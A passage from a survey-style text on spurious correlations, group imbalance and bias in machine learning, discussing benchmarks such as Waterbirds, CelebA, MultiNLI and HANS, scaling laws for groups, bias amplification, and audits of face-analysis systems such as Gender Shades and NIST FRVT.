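The theories predict that a model trained on skewed data will fail in the cells where a shortcut gives the wrong answer, but most of them rest on simplified models and invented data. To test this prediction on real photographs and text, researchers need a dataset with a known spurious feature recorded for every example. They can then sort the test examples into cells and measure accuracy in each. Some researchers build such a dataset by choosing which attribute goes with which label, while others look for a correlation in an existing dataset.

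### Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, used both approaches to set up three benchmarks that became standard.

The Waterbirds dataset consists of images of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl are labelled "waterbird", and all other birds are labelled "landbird". In the training set, 95% of waterbirds have an ocean or a lake behind them and 95% of landbirds have a forest, so only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. In the test set, half the birds of each kind appear on land and half on water, which gives enough examples to measure accuracy on the rare combinations of bird and background. The average accuracy weights each combination by its share of the training data.

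In CelebA, a dataset of portraits labelled for 40 attributes, hair colour was already correlated with sex. Sagawa and colleagues trained models on it to tell blond hair from dark, with sex as the spurious feature. Blond men appear in 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. Hypotheses that contain "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing" are unusually often contradictions. A model that treats "nobody" as a sign of contradiction will misclassify pairs such as "The shop was empty" and "Nobody was in the shop", where the first sentence implies the second. Dividing the pairs by label and by whether the hypothesis contains a negation word gives six groups. The smallest, in which the premise implies a hypothesis with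 a negation word, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs.

For the images, the researchers used ResNet-50, an image network already trained on other photographs. For MultiNLI they used BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of text. Standard training on each benchmark produced these results:

| Benchmark | Smallest cell's share of training data | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
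|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.2% | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 0.7% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

These groups are so small that misclassifying 40% of the waterbirds on land lowers average accuracy by only about half a percentage point, as does misclassifying 59% of the blond men.

Accuracy on the training data was at least 99.9% in every cell. The CelebA network classified almost every blond man in its training data correctly, yet it recognised fewer than half of the new ones. A developer who checked each cell only on the training data would have missed the problem. A network that used a shortcut and memorised the exceptions would produce this pattern. However, a network that used no shortcut might also generalise badly in a small cell because it had few examples to learn from.

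Results from shorter training help to separate these explanations. After one pass through the Waterbirds training data, the network had an average test accuracy of 93.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 6.7%. A rule that used only the background would score 95% and 0%, so the network behaved much like such a rule. It had not memorised the minority examples, since its accuracy on the worst group in the training data was only 7.1%. After 300 passes, worst-group test accuracy had risen to 60.0%. The network learned the background first and some features of the birds later, as the theories of training predict. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 25.0% after one pass to 41.1% after 50. On MultiNLI it barely changed, from 66.0% after three passes to 65.7% after 20.

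A strong penalty on squared weights also made the networks rely more on the spurious feature. They could no longer fit every training example, and worst-group accuracy under standard training fell to 21.3% on Waterbirds and 37.8% on CelebA, although average accuracy stayed above 95% on both.

### Annotation artefacts and the HANS test

Negation words in MultiNLI became informative because of how people wrote the sentences. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, examined MultiNLI and an older collection, SNLI. For both, paid online workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis that had to be true, one that might be true and one that had to be false. The workers seem to have repeatedly used a few shortcuts. To contradict a premise, they often negated it. To write something that followed from it, they replaced specific words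 with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". To write something that might be true, they added a reason or a purpose. The instructions may have encouraged this, because the sample answers for SNLI included some of the same shortcuts.

Patterns of this kind are called annotation artefacts. To measure how well they predict the label, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The task is to decide how a hypothesis relates to its premise, which this classifier never saw, yet it labelled 67.0% of SNLI correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI it scored about 53%, compared with about 35%.

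This shows that the clues exist, though a model that sees both sentences might still ignore them. The researchers therefore divided the test pairs into "easy" ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. On MultiNLI pairs from the same kinds of text as the training data, it scored 87.6% on the easy part and 64.1% on the hard part. Some hard pairs may be difficult for reasons unrelated to artefacts, so the gaps only roughly measure the model's reliance on them.

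Deleting the easy examples would not necessarily fix the data. If someone removed every contradiction containing "no", the word would become a clue for the other two classes instead. As Gururangan and colleagues point out, no individual example is incorrect, so the problem is the mix of examples across classes.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, designed a more direct test of what models had learned. They suspected models of using three rules about sentence structure, and counted the MultiNLI training pairs that supported and contradicted each:

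| Suspected rule: the premise implies... | Example where the rule fails | Supporting pairs | Contradicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| any hypothesis made of its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 |
| any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" does not imply "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
| any complete grammatical unit within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

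Each rule gives the correct label for 89% to 95% of the pairs it covers, much like the background in Waterbirds. The exceptions may not stop a model from relying on the rule. In 133 of the 261 pairs that contradict the word-overlap rule, only the premise contains a negation, so a model could learn that a negation in the premise means "contradiction" and still use the rule for other pairs.

The test set, HANS, consists of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. The rules give the right answer for half of them and the wrong answer for the rest. McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT. All four were almost always right when the rules were right. When the rules were wrong, accuracy was mostly below 10%, although guessing would have given 50%. BERT did better than the others on some sentence types, but scored 0% on pairs that swapped the subject and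 object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor".

The sentences also confuse people somewhat. On a sample of them, online workers averaged 76% accuracy and linguists 97%. But the workers did about equally well whether the hypothesis followed from the premise (75%) or not (77%), so they were not using the models' rules.

To test whether the training data was causing the failures, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MultiNLI, increasing its size by about 8%, and retrained the same four models. The retrained models did very well on HANS, except that the one with no information about word order still failed where word order mattered. BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI did not fall. The architectures had not changed, so the original data must have been part of the problem.

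But the new pairs came from the same templates as the test, so the models might have memorised the templates. When the researchers left some sentence types out of the added data, BERT handled some of them well but scored 0% on passive sentences where the hypothesis did follow. It probably learned from the other passive examples that a passive premise means "does not follow", which would be a new shortcut. BERT also improved on a separate dataset with a different vocabulary, especially on short sentences. The models' design also affected the results, since a model that received each sentence's grammatical structure did better on some of the exceptions than two others trained on the same pairs.

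### Results from 2025 and 2026

Waterbirds and CelebA have far more minority examples than many specialised datasets would have. Delzer and Bender (2026) tested harsher conditions in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. For four of their five datasets, they used only 800 training images, with eight in each minority cell. They trained an 18-layer network without pretraining it on other images.

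These four datasets came in two versions. In the two-sided version, the spurious feature matched each label 98% of the time. In the one-sided version, it split 98 to 2 for one label and evenly for the other, leaving a single minority cell. The fifth dataset, of ovarian follicles, was too small to resample, so it kept its natural correlation. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test images after standard training.

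| Label | Spurious feature | Two-sided | One-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | 1.8% | 12.0% |
| Smiling (CelebA) | Opacity of an added watermark | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Blond hair (CelebA) | Sex | 38.2% | 40.6% |
| Cancer in a tissue image | Colour cast of the hospital's images | 9.2% | 42.1% |
| Maturity of an ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle | 48.1% (natural correlation) | |

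Worst-group accuracy was below 10% in four of the nine cases. Ordinary validation, which checks the model on data held back from training, would not have revealed this. In the two-sided squares dataset, validation accuracy was 97.5% because the validation images had the same skew as the training images. Checking each cell separately would have helped little, since a minority cell had only two validation images, so its accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

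Delzer and Bender attribute the milder failures on blond hair to the fact that sex is a complex visual feature. A network has to combine many cues to recognise it, while a watermark's opacity is simple. This agrees with the theory of simplicity bias, but the comparison does not test the theory cleanly because the label changes from smiling to hair colour along with the spurious feature.

Pretrained networks with more data usually fail less severely, though results vary widely. In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) compare their method with standard-training figures from Yang and colleagues (2023). In those figures, a pretrained ResNet-50 reaches 69.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 62.6% on CelebA. The CelebA figure is more than 20 points above the 41.1% reported for the same kind of network in 2019. But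 the 2019 experiments produced CelebA figures from 25.0% to 47.8%, depending on the weight penalty and the length of training, so a standard-training figure reflects the training settings as well as the dataset.

The problem persists in newer pretrained networks. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) reports worst-group accuracies from 20% to 84% for four image networks given standard training on Waterbirds and CelebA. The networks include CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, and DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. Sarridis and colleagues note that blond men are typically the worst group even for models that classify hair colour without any training on CelebA.

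Results are better for language. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) reports much higher worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI with DeBERTa-v3, a successor to BERT, and suggests that the most likely reason is general improvements in language models since BERT.

Researchers still make the old benchmarks harder. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) tests CLIP models on a version of Waterbirds in which bird type and background are 100% correlated, so the training data contain no minority examples.

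### Disputes over validity

Nobody needs a program that sorts birds pasted onto forests, and critics can reasonably ask what such a benchmark says about real systems. The advantage of an artificial dataset is that researchers can change the correlation and leave everything else alone. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, did so with a measure of how much the spurious feature adds to the difficulty of a task. They trained one model in the standard way and another with extra weight on the small cells, which discourages the shortcut. They then compared how probable each model made the correct labels in the worst cell:

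$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{correct labels in worst cell} \mid \text{weighted model})}{P(\text{correct labels in worst cell} \mid \text{standard model})}$$

A positive *K* means discouraging the shortcut helps. *K* rose as Bell and colleagues strengthened the correlation in altered versions of Waterbirds and CelebA. Adding noise to the Waterbirds backgrounds lowered *K*, but only when the backgrounds were correlated with the labels. These results are good evidence that the skew itself causes part of the failure on both benchmarks, because a general difficulty with blond men, or with birds on forest backgrounds, would not grow with the correlation.

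Bell and colleagues' main complaint is that benchmarks disagree about which training methods work. The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects in varied settings. They proposed that a good benchmark should pass three tests:

- Standard training should do worse in some cells than in others.
- Different training methods should get different scores.
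- The benchmark should rank methods much as other benchmarks with a similar *K* do.

Waterbirds and CelebA did well on all three. ImageNetBG, which tests reliance on image backgrounds, failed all three, and MultiNLI failed the last.

Even if a benchmark is a poor guide to choosing a remedy, it can still show that standard training serves some cells badly. Under standard training, the standard deviation of accuracy across cells was 12.7 percentage points on Waterbirds, 23.6 on CelebA and 10.8 on MultiNLI. It was negligible only on ImageNetBG, at 0.7.

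It is less clear how much of MultiNLI's unevenness comes from negation words. Its *K* was −0.15, which suggests that they are not the main difficulty. But Bell and colleagues calculated *K* with BERT for text and an image network for pictures, and acknowledge that values from different models cannot be compared. The third test relies on such comparisons, so MultiNLI's failure on it is weak evidence. In the 2019 experiments, a training method that focuses on the worst cell raised MultiNLI's worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 77.7% with the same data, so the low accuracy was at least partly avoidable.

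Bell and colleagues found a low *K* for Dollar Street, a set of photographs of household objects from around the world. Earlier research had found that image models do much worse on pictures from non-Western regions. Because *K* is low, a spurious correlation is probably not the main reason for that disparity, and a method designed to remove shortcuts might do little to reduce it.

Label errors can badly distort a small cell, but they cannot explain most of the gap. Delzer and Bender note that CelebA's labels are known to be inconsistent and sometimes wrong. If annotators had marked 300 dark-haired men as blond, more than a fifth of the training images labelled as blond men would be mislabelled. But with the same labels, the method that focuses on the worst cell reached 88.9% worst-group accuracy, compared with 47.8% for standard training tuned in a similar way.

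The benchmarks may also be too easy because the few minority examples in the training set usually resemble those in the test set. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) divided the data between training and testing differently so that this no longer held. Methods that had done well on the standard split then failed, although the researchers had added no noise or outside data.

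Benchmark experiments also simplify the problem because researchers know the spurious feature in advance. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) argues that the standard benchmarks cover few correlations and narrow tasks. These benchmarks show what happens when a particular correlation is present, but they don't measure how often harmful correlations occur in the training data of deployed systems.

The choice of tasks matters most for questions of fairness. CelebA is the only one of the three standard benchmarks with a demographic attribute, and its task is to predict hair colour, not to make a decision about a person. If "blond" is the positive label, the accuracy on blond men is the true positive rate for men, which is one of the quantities in the equalized odds difference. But a man does not lose a job or a diagnosis when the model wrongly labels him dark-haired. Researchers also can't use the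 size of the gap on CelebA to estimate the gap in hiring or medicine, where the core features and the strength of the correlation would be different. Bell and colleagues object to the gender attribute because an outside annotator assigned each face one of two genders, which they say could reinforce views that harm non-binary and gender-nonconforming people. They argue that researchers should not use CelebA as a benchmark, although it did well on their tests.

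## Experiments that vary the share of each group in the training data

In Waterbirds and CelebA, the attribute is correlated with the label. Researchers study group imbalance instead by changing only the number of training examples from each group, retraining the model, and comparing the results for each group.

### The sex ratio in chest X-rays

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained networks to detect 14 diseases, using a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. They varied the share of training images that came from women, setting it at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and repeated the experiment on 20 random splits of the data. Each split had as many cases of each disease among men as among women, so sex did not predict the diagnosis and using it as a shortcut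 would not have improved a network's predictions.

The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the disease than to a random patient without it. Networks trained only on men did consistently worse on women than networks trained only on women, and the reverse was true for men. When one sex supplied 25% of the images, the average AUC for that sex across the diseases was still significantly lower than with a balanced training set. But networks trained on a balanced set did about as well on each sex as networks trained only on that sex. The researchers saw the same tendency with two other network designs and in a second collection of 224,316 X-rays.

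Because only the mix changed, the experiment is strong evidence that the imbalance caused the drop, but weaker evidence that the drop was large. The 20 splits reuse the same patients, so even a small difference can be statistically significant if it recurs in most of them. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the share of women from the effect of their number, because cutting their share from 50% to 25% of a fixed total also halves the number of women the network is trained on.

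### A scaling law for groups

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula that separates a group's own sample size from the size of the whole dataset. A model's average loss, or error, on group *g* is roughly

$$\text{loss}_g \approx \sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-q} + \delta_g$$

Here *n<sub>g</sub>* is the number of training examples from the group and *n* is the total number. The constants σ² and τ² set how much each count matters, *p* and *q* set how quickly the benefit of extra examples shrinks, and δ is the error that remains however much data is added.

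Rolf and colleagues derive this form for a simple case in which two groups have the same relation between features and outcome but different baselines. Examples from either group help the model learn the shared relation, but only a group's own examples help it learn that group's baseline. τ is zero if the groups need entirely separate models, and σ is zero if group membership is irrelevant to the task and the model ignores it.

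Two invented tasks show the difference. Each has 10,000 training examples, *p* and *q* equal to one half, and a minimum error of 5%. In the first task, the groups mostly need different rules (σ² = 2 and τ² = 0.2). In the second, one rule serves both groups fairly well (σ² = 0.2 and τ² = 2).

| Small group's examples, out of 10,000 | Its error if the groups need different rules | Its error if one rule serves both |
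|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25.2% | 9.0% |
| 400 | 15.2% | 8.0% |
| 1,600 | 10.2% | 7.5% |
| 5,000 | 8.0% | 7.3% |

In the first task, increasing the small group from 100 to 400 examples cuts its error by 10 points, while increasing it from 1,600 to 5,000 cuts it by only about two. In the second task, even raising the group's share from 1% to 50% cuts its error by less than two points. Adding 10,000 large-group examples to the original 100 small-group and 9,900 large-group examples would barely lower the small group's error in the first task (25.2% to 25.1%) but would lower it somewhat in the second (9.0% to 8.4%).

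The large group loses little from the change. In the first task, assuming the same constants for both groups, cutting the large group from 9,900 examples to 8,400 raises its error only from 7.2% to 7.4%. So even a developer who cares only about average error should oversample small groups. Rolf and colleagues proved that when σ and the exponents are the same for all groups, the mix with the lowest average error gives a small group more than its share of the population. If *p* is one half, a group that makes up 10% of the population should supply about 19% of the training data.

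They tested the law on five datasets of photographs, skin lesions, book reviews, online courses and census incomes. They kept the total number of training examples fixed and varied one group's share from 0% to 100%. Average error changed little over the middle of the range, even where the groups' own errors changed considerably. In the photograph task, which was to tell whether an animal or vehicle moves by air or land, average error rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training set. A group's error in that task depended almost entirely on its own number of examples. In the three tasks without images, both terms of the law played a part.

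Extra data can hurt performance, although the law assumes it never does. One source supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 skin images in the full training set, and all 7,401 were benign. Leaving that source out of training raised AUC from 0.890 to 0.905 on images from the other sources.

The constants are also hard to estimate. Rolf and colleagues fitted the law to a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews and used it to choose the mix of genres for a larger training set. On average, that mix gave a lower error for the worse-off genre than equal numbers or population shares did. But across ten pilot samples, the recommended share of one genre in a set of 40,000 reviews ranged from almost zero to 82%.

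### When balance matters

*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers could predict which of the two invented tasks a real one resembles from how a model represents the groups internally. Before a network's last layer chooses a label, the earlier layers turn the input into a list of numbers called its latent representation. If men and women with the same diagnosis have similar representations, a last layer fitted to men should work for women too. If their representations differ, the last layer needs examples of both. Alloula and colleagues call this the latent separation hypothesis.

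The first experiment used handwritten digits in red or green, which a network had to classify as odd or even. The network has to recognise the digit to do this, but its colour is irrelevant. The representations of low digits (below five) and high digits (five and above) were about twice as far apart as those of red and green digits. As the hypothesis predicts, accuracy on low or high digits fell sharply when that group became scarce in the training data, while accuracy on red or green digits hardly changed when those were scarce.

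Alloula and colleagues also proved a limit on how much the mix can matter. They measure separation by total variation distance, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Suppose the distance between the groups is at most ε among examples with the same label, and that two last layers are fitted to different mixes. Then their accuracies on group *a* satisfy

$$|\text{Acc}'_a - \text{Acc}''_a| \le 2\varepsilon + |\text{Acc}' - \text{Acc}''|$$

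where the last term is the difference in overall accuracy. If ε is 0.05 and overall accuracy differs by one point, accuracy on the group can differ by at most 11 points. This is a loose limit, and it does not show that well-separated groups must be sensitive to the mix. The researchers also estimated ε by comparing the representations one number at a time and averaging the results, which can understate the distance between the full distributions.

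The experiments therefore provide most of the evidence. Alloula and colleagues trained models on a random sample of each dataset, then trained them further on 11 sets of equal size, across which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. The table gives the fitted change in a group's accuracy over that range, averaged over the two groups, when the further training could update every layer. In the comments data, the groups are comments that do or do not mention a characteristic. A random split into two groups indicates how much of the change could be noise.

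| Task | Demographic attributes | Other attributes | Random split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays | Sex 0.4 points, race −0.3, age 0.9 | Angle of view 3.4, type of scanner 2.6 | 0.0 |
| Malignant skin lesions | Sex 5.8, age 4.9 | Source of the images 12.9, place on the body 8.2 | −1.0 |
| Toxic online comments | Gender 2.3, race 3.7, sexual orientation 9.4 | Year of the comment 1.3 | 0.8 |

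Attributes with greater separation were generally more sensitive to the mix of groups in the training data. The correlation ranged from 0.33 to 0.93 across the datasets when the researchers retrained all the layers or trained models from scratch. Each dataset supplied only about five to ten attributes, so the individual correlations are imprecise. Alloula and colleagues also say that existing explanations fail, including the idea that a model gains most from extra data on groups it handles badly. Their claim is a little too strong, because a group's initial accuracy was significantly correlated with its sensitivity in two of the three real datasets.

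To test whether separation between the groups' representations causes the sensitivity to the training mix, Alloula and colleagues added a penalty that pushed the representations together during the initial training on chest X-rays. Separation fell by about 13%, and the effect of the mix disappeared. But that effect had been only one percentage point, and overall accuracy fell from 79.4% to 73.7%. The model may have become insensitive to the mix partly because it had learned less about the disease. They call this evidence preliminary.

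The hypothesis was more useful as a practical guide to which attributes to balance. In two large radiology models, trained by other teams on over a million images each, separation was greatest for attributes such as the angle of view and smaller for sex and race. Balancing the training data by view or procedure raised average group accuracy by two to three points, while balancing it by sex or race made little difference.

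Other researchers have also found that balance has little effect. Alloula and colleagues cite medical imaging studies by Weng and colleagues (2023) and Čevora and colleagues (2025) with cases where performance on women stayed constant or fell as the share of women rose. Earlier training on chest X-rays may help explain why these results, and the 0.4-point effect of sex in the table, differ from those of Larrazabal and colleagues. The networks in the 2020 experiment had no such training, so a network given only men's images had no information about women's. The models behind the table had already been trained on 33,237 chest X-rays of both sexes. When Alloula and colleagues trained models from scratch, the same change in the mix changed error about ten times as much as when they adjusted only the last layer. The studies also used different diseases and measures, which may account for some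 of the difference.

### Bias amplification

A model can link sex to its task even when its training data are balanced, and its predictions can be more skewed than the data when they are not. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) found this second effect, called bias amplification, in models that name the activity in a photograph and the person doing it. Men were the cooks in 33% of the training images of cooking but in only 16% of the images that the model labelled as cooking. Across all activities, the share of the sex that was more common in the training data was on average 5.0 percentage points higher in the predictions. The average increase was 3.6 points for objects in a second dataset. For strongly skewed activities it was 7.2 points, although fewer than half of all activities showed any amplification.

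The most accurate rule for the hiring archive also exaggerated the gap in its data. A model that cannot identify a cook's sex will be right most often if it predicts "woman". A model that identified the cook's sex in half the pictures and predicted "woman" in the rest would label the cook as a man in 16.5% of all the pictures, close to the observed 16%.

Zhao and colleagues reduced the amplification without changing the data or retraining the model. They adjusted its scores across the whole test set to bring the sex ratio for each activity within five points of the training ratio. This cut average amplification by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, while accuracy fell by less than 0.2 points. But the method only brings predictions closer to the training data, so the model still described most cooks as women.

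Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, asked whether balancing the data would solve the problem for models that do not have to predict anyone's sex. They trained a second network, the attacker, to guess the sex of the person in a photograph. In one test the attacker saw only the correct labels, such as "cooking" or "fork", and in another only the model's outputs. The attacker's success rate is called leakage, and random guessing would be right half the time.

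A model that makes random mistakes leaks less than the correct labels do. Wang and colleagues therefore corrupted the labels at random until they were only as accurate as the model, and defined amplification as the model's leakage minus that of the corrupted labels. The balanced sets have nearly equal numbers of men and women for every label.

| Training set | Leakage from correct labels | Leakage from corrupted labels | Leakage from the model | Amplification |
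|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, original | 67.7% | 60.5% | 70.5% | 9.9 points |
| Objects, balanced | 53.2% | 52.9% | 63.2% | 10.4 points |
| Activities, original | 68.3% | 56.5% | 76.9% | 20.5 points |
| Activities, balanced | 54.0% | 53.2% | 74.8% | 21.6 points |

Balancing almost removed the leakage from the labels but did not reduce amplification. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models used features nobody had labelled. Suppose a dataset shows as many men as women cooking, but children often appear in the cooking pictures and appear with women more often than with men across the whole dataset. A model could learn to treat a child as a sign of cooking and then wrongly label women as cooking more often than men.

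The comparison has some weaknesses. Balancing cut the object dataset from 22,826 training images to 6,156, and the models became less accurate, but there was no unbalanced dataset of the same size for comparison. The attacker saw the model's exact scores but only yes-or-no labels from the dataset. Scores carry more information, which may account for part of the measured amplification. Leakage is also not in itself an unfair decision. Still, the results show that having equal numbers of men and women for each label does not remove information about sex from a model's outputs.

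### Data or algorithm

These experiments bear on a dispute that became public in June 2020, when a tool for sharpening blurred photographs turned a picture of Barack Obama into one of a white man. Stinson (2025), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, recounts that Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied, "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He said the tool had learned from mostly white faces and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. This led to an angry argument on Twitter with Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team. Stinson argues that algorithms can be biased too.

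The chest X-ray experiment supports part of LeCun's position, because the disparity changed when only the mix of men and women in the training data changed. But the experiment used the same training method throughout, so it cannot show that the method plays no part. LeCun's imagined test has the same limitation. If the tool made everyone look African after training on Senegalese faces, it would fail a different minority, and another method might have served both groups better.

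Changing the method while keeping the data fixed also changes the disparity, as the adjustment by Zhao and colleagues shows. Wang and colleagues used adversarial training, in which a network learns its task while preventing a second network from guessing the person's sex from its internal representation. On the original, unbalanced data, this cut amplification from 9.9 to 4.6 points for objects and from 20.5 to 6.6 for activities. The models' F1 score, which combines missed labels and false ones, fell by 1.2 and 2.3 points respectively. At least by this measure, then, the disparity does not come from the data alone.

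Rolf and colleagues compared changing the mix of groups in the training data with giving scarce groups more weight during training, and found that the mix had the more consistent influence. Extra weight helped most when a group was very rare, but it helped less than starting with a good mix. It had little effect with some models, and it increased the error on the book reviews.

Dividing a disparity into a share from the data and a share from the method of choosing a rule makes little sense, because the two interact. In the hiring archive, the most accurate rule based on sex widened a 50-point gap to 100 points. If the archive had contained no base-rate gap, choosing the most accurate rule would have treated men and women alike. A rule that hired at random, at the archive's rate for each sex, would have kept the gap at 50 points but been 64% accurate instead of 72%.

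In *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?*, Mehta (2025) claims that spurious correlations and group imbalance have matching effects across different network designs. This would support the view that unfair behaviour comes from the training data, but the evidence is weak. The paper does not describe the dataset used in one of its six main comparisons, and its proof uses Fano's inequality as an upper bound on a model's error when the inequality gives a lower bound.

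Part of the dispute is over what "algorithm" means. Stinson takes an algorithm to be a set of rules for a particular task and gives an example that involves no training data. Toronto-area school boards assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order and did not hire enough teachers in time. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons. Correcting the "data" would have meant changing the pupils' names. The example shows that a neutral-looking rule can discriminate, but it offers little evidence about how trained models behave. Stinson also separates where bias enters a system from who is to blame for it, since a developer can be at fault for using a skewed dataset as well as for choosing a bad method.

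In *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”*, Hooker points to choices that developers may not think of as affecting fairness, such as how long to train a model and whether to use differential privacy, which limits the influence of any one training example. Both can affect accuracy for groups that are scarce in the data. According to *Bias in the Machine?*, a discussion of ethics in AI development, Hooker also argues that correcting the data requires developers to know in advance which attributes will cause harm and to have complete labels for them. This would have been hard with the photographs, where a developer who had balanced men and women for every labelled object would also have needed to anticipate the effect of children in the images.

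## Audits of face-analysis, toxic-comment and hiring systems

Auditors of a working system usually cannot change its training data and often cannot see it. They give the system test cases, or collect decisions it has already made, and compare the results for different groups. This can prove that a disparity exists, but auditors have to infer the cause from the pattern of errors. Research on toxic-comment classifiers is a partial exception, because the researchers had the training data and could retrain the models.

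### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known audit of face-analysis software, tested services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify photographed faces as male or female.

Buolamwini and Gebru first examined the photographs that other researchers were using to test face-analysis software. An earlier estimate had put Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard collection of celebrity faces, at 77.5% male and 83.5% White. For two newer collections, IJB-A and Adience, they recorded each person's skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use, and counted the first three types as lighter and the other three as darker. Few of the people in either collection were darker-skinned women, so Buolamwini and Gebru built a new one, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal,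 South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden.

| Collection | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJB-A | 4.4% | 16.0% | 20.2% | 59.4% |
| Adience | 7.4% | 6.4% | 44.6% | 41.6% |
| Pilot Parliaments | 21.3% | 25.0% | 23.3% | 30.3% |

The services made these errors on the new benchmark in spring 2017:

| Service | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
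|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

(The paper calls its accuracy figures "positive predictive values", but they fit the numbers of men and women in the benchmark only if they are the share of each group that a service classified correctly.)

The European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose than the African ones. To test whether this explained the disparity, Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on the 437 South African portraits, which were sharp, evenly lit and included people of both lighter and darker skin. The services misclassified 24% to 36% of the darker women, at most 5.7% of the darker men and at most 1.6% of the lighter men or women. Differences between the parliaments' photographs therefore cannot be the main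 cause, although only 91 of the South Africans had lighter skin. Camera settings may still have contributed, because the defaults often expose lighter skin better.

Face++ classified almost every darker man correctly, but this does not show that it worked well on darker skin, because a service that had low confidence on darker faces and defaulted to "man" in uncertain cases would produce the same pattern. Microsoft and Face++ returned only a label, so the auditors could not check whether a different cut-off would have moved some of the errors from women to men.

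Of the four data faults, scarcity fits these results best. But IJB-A and Adience are test collections, and none of the companies said what data it had used for training. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that Microsoft quickly and dramatically improved its results on Black women by balancing its datasets. If Microsoft changed nothing else, that is stronger evidence for scarcity than the make-up of the test collections. To establish whether scarcity was the cause, a company would have to train the same network on two datasets of equal size that differed only in the share of darker-skinned women.

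### Face recognition tests at NIST

Face recognition software compares two photographs to determine whether they show the same person. A false positive matches two different people, and a false negative misses a real match. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, ran 189 algorithms on 18.27 million photographs for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). False positive rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates often differed by a factor of less than three. On good-quality photographs from immigration benefit applications, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for Eastern Europeans.

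Image quality seems to explain some of the false negatives. In American police photographs, taken with standardised equipment, Black people had the lowest false negative rate. In lower-quality photographs from border crossings, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher false negative rates. But false positives varied between groups even when the photographs were good.

Several algorithms from China had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, which is the best clue that training data matters. But NIST did not see the training data, so a developer's location is only a stand-in for it, and Grother and colleagues did not try to analyse cause and effect.

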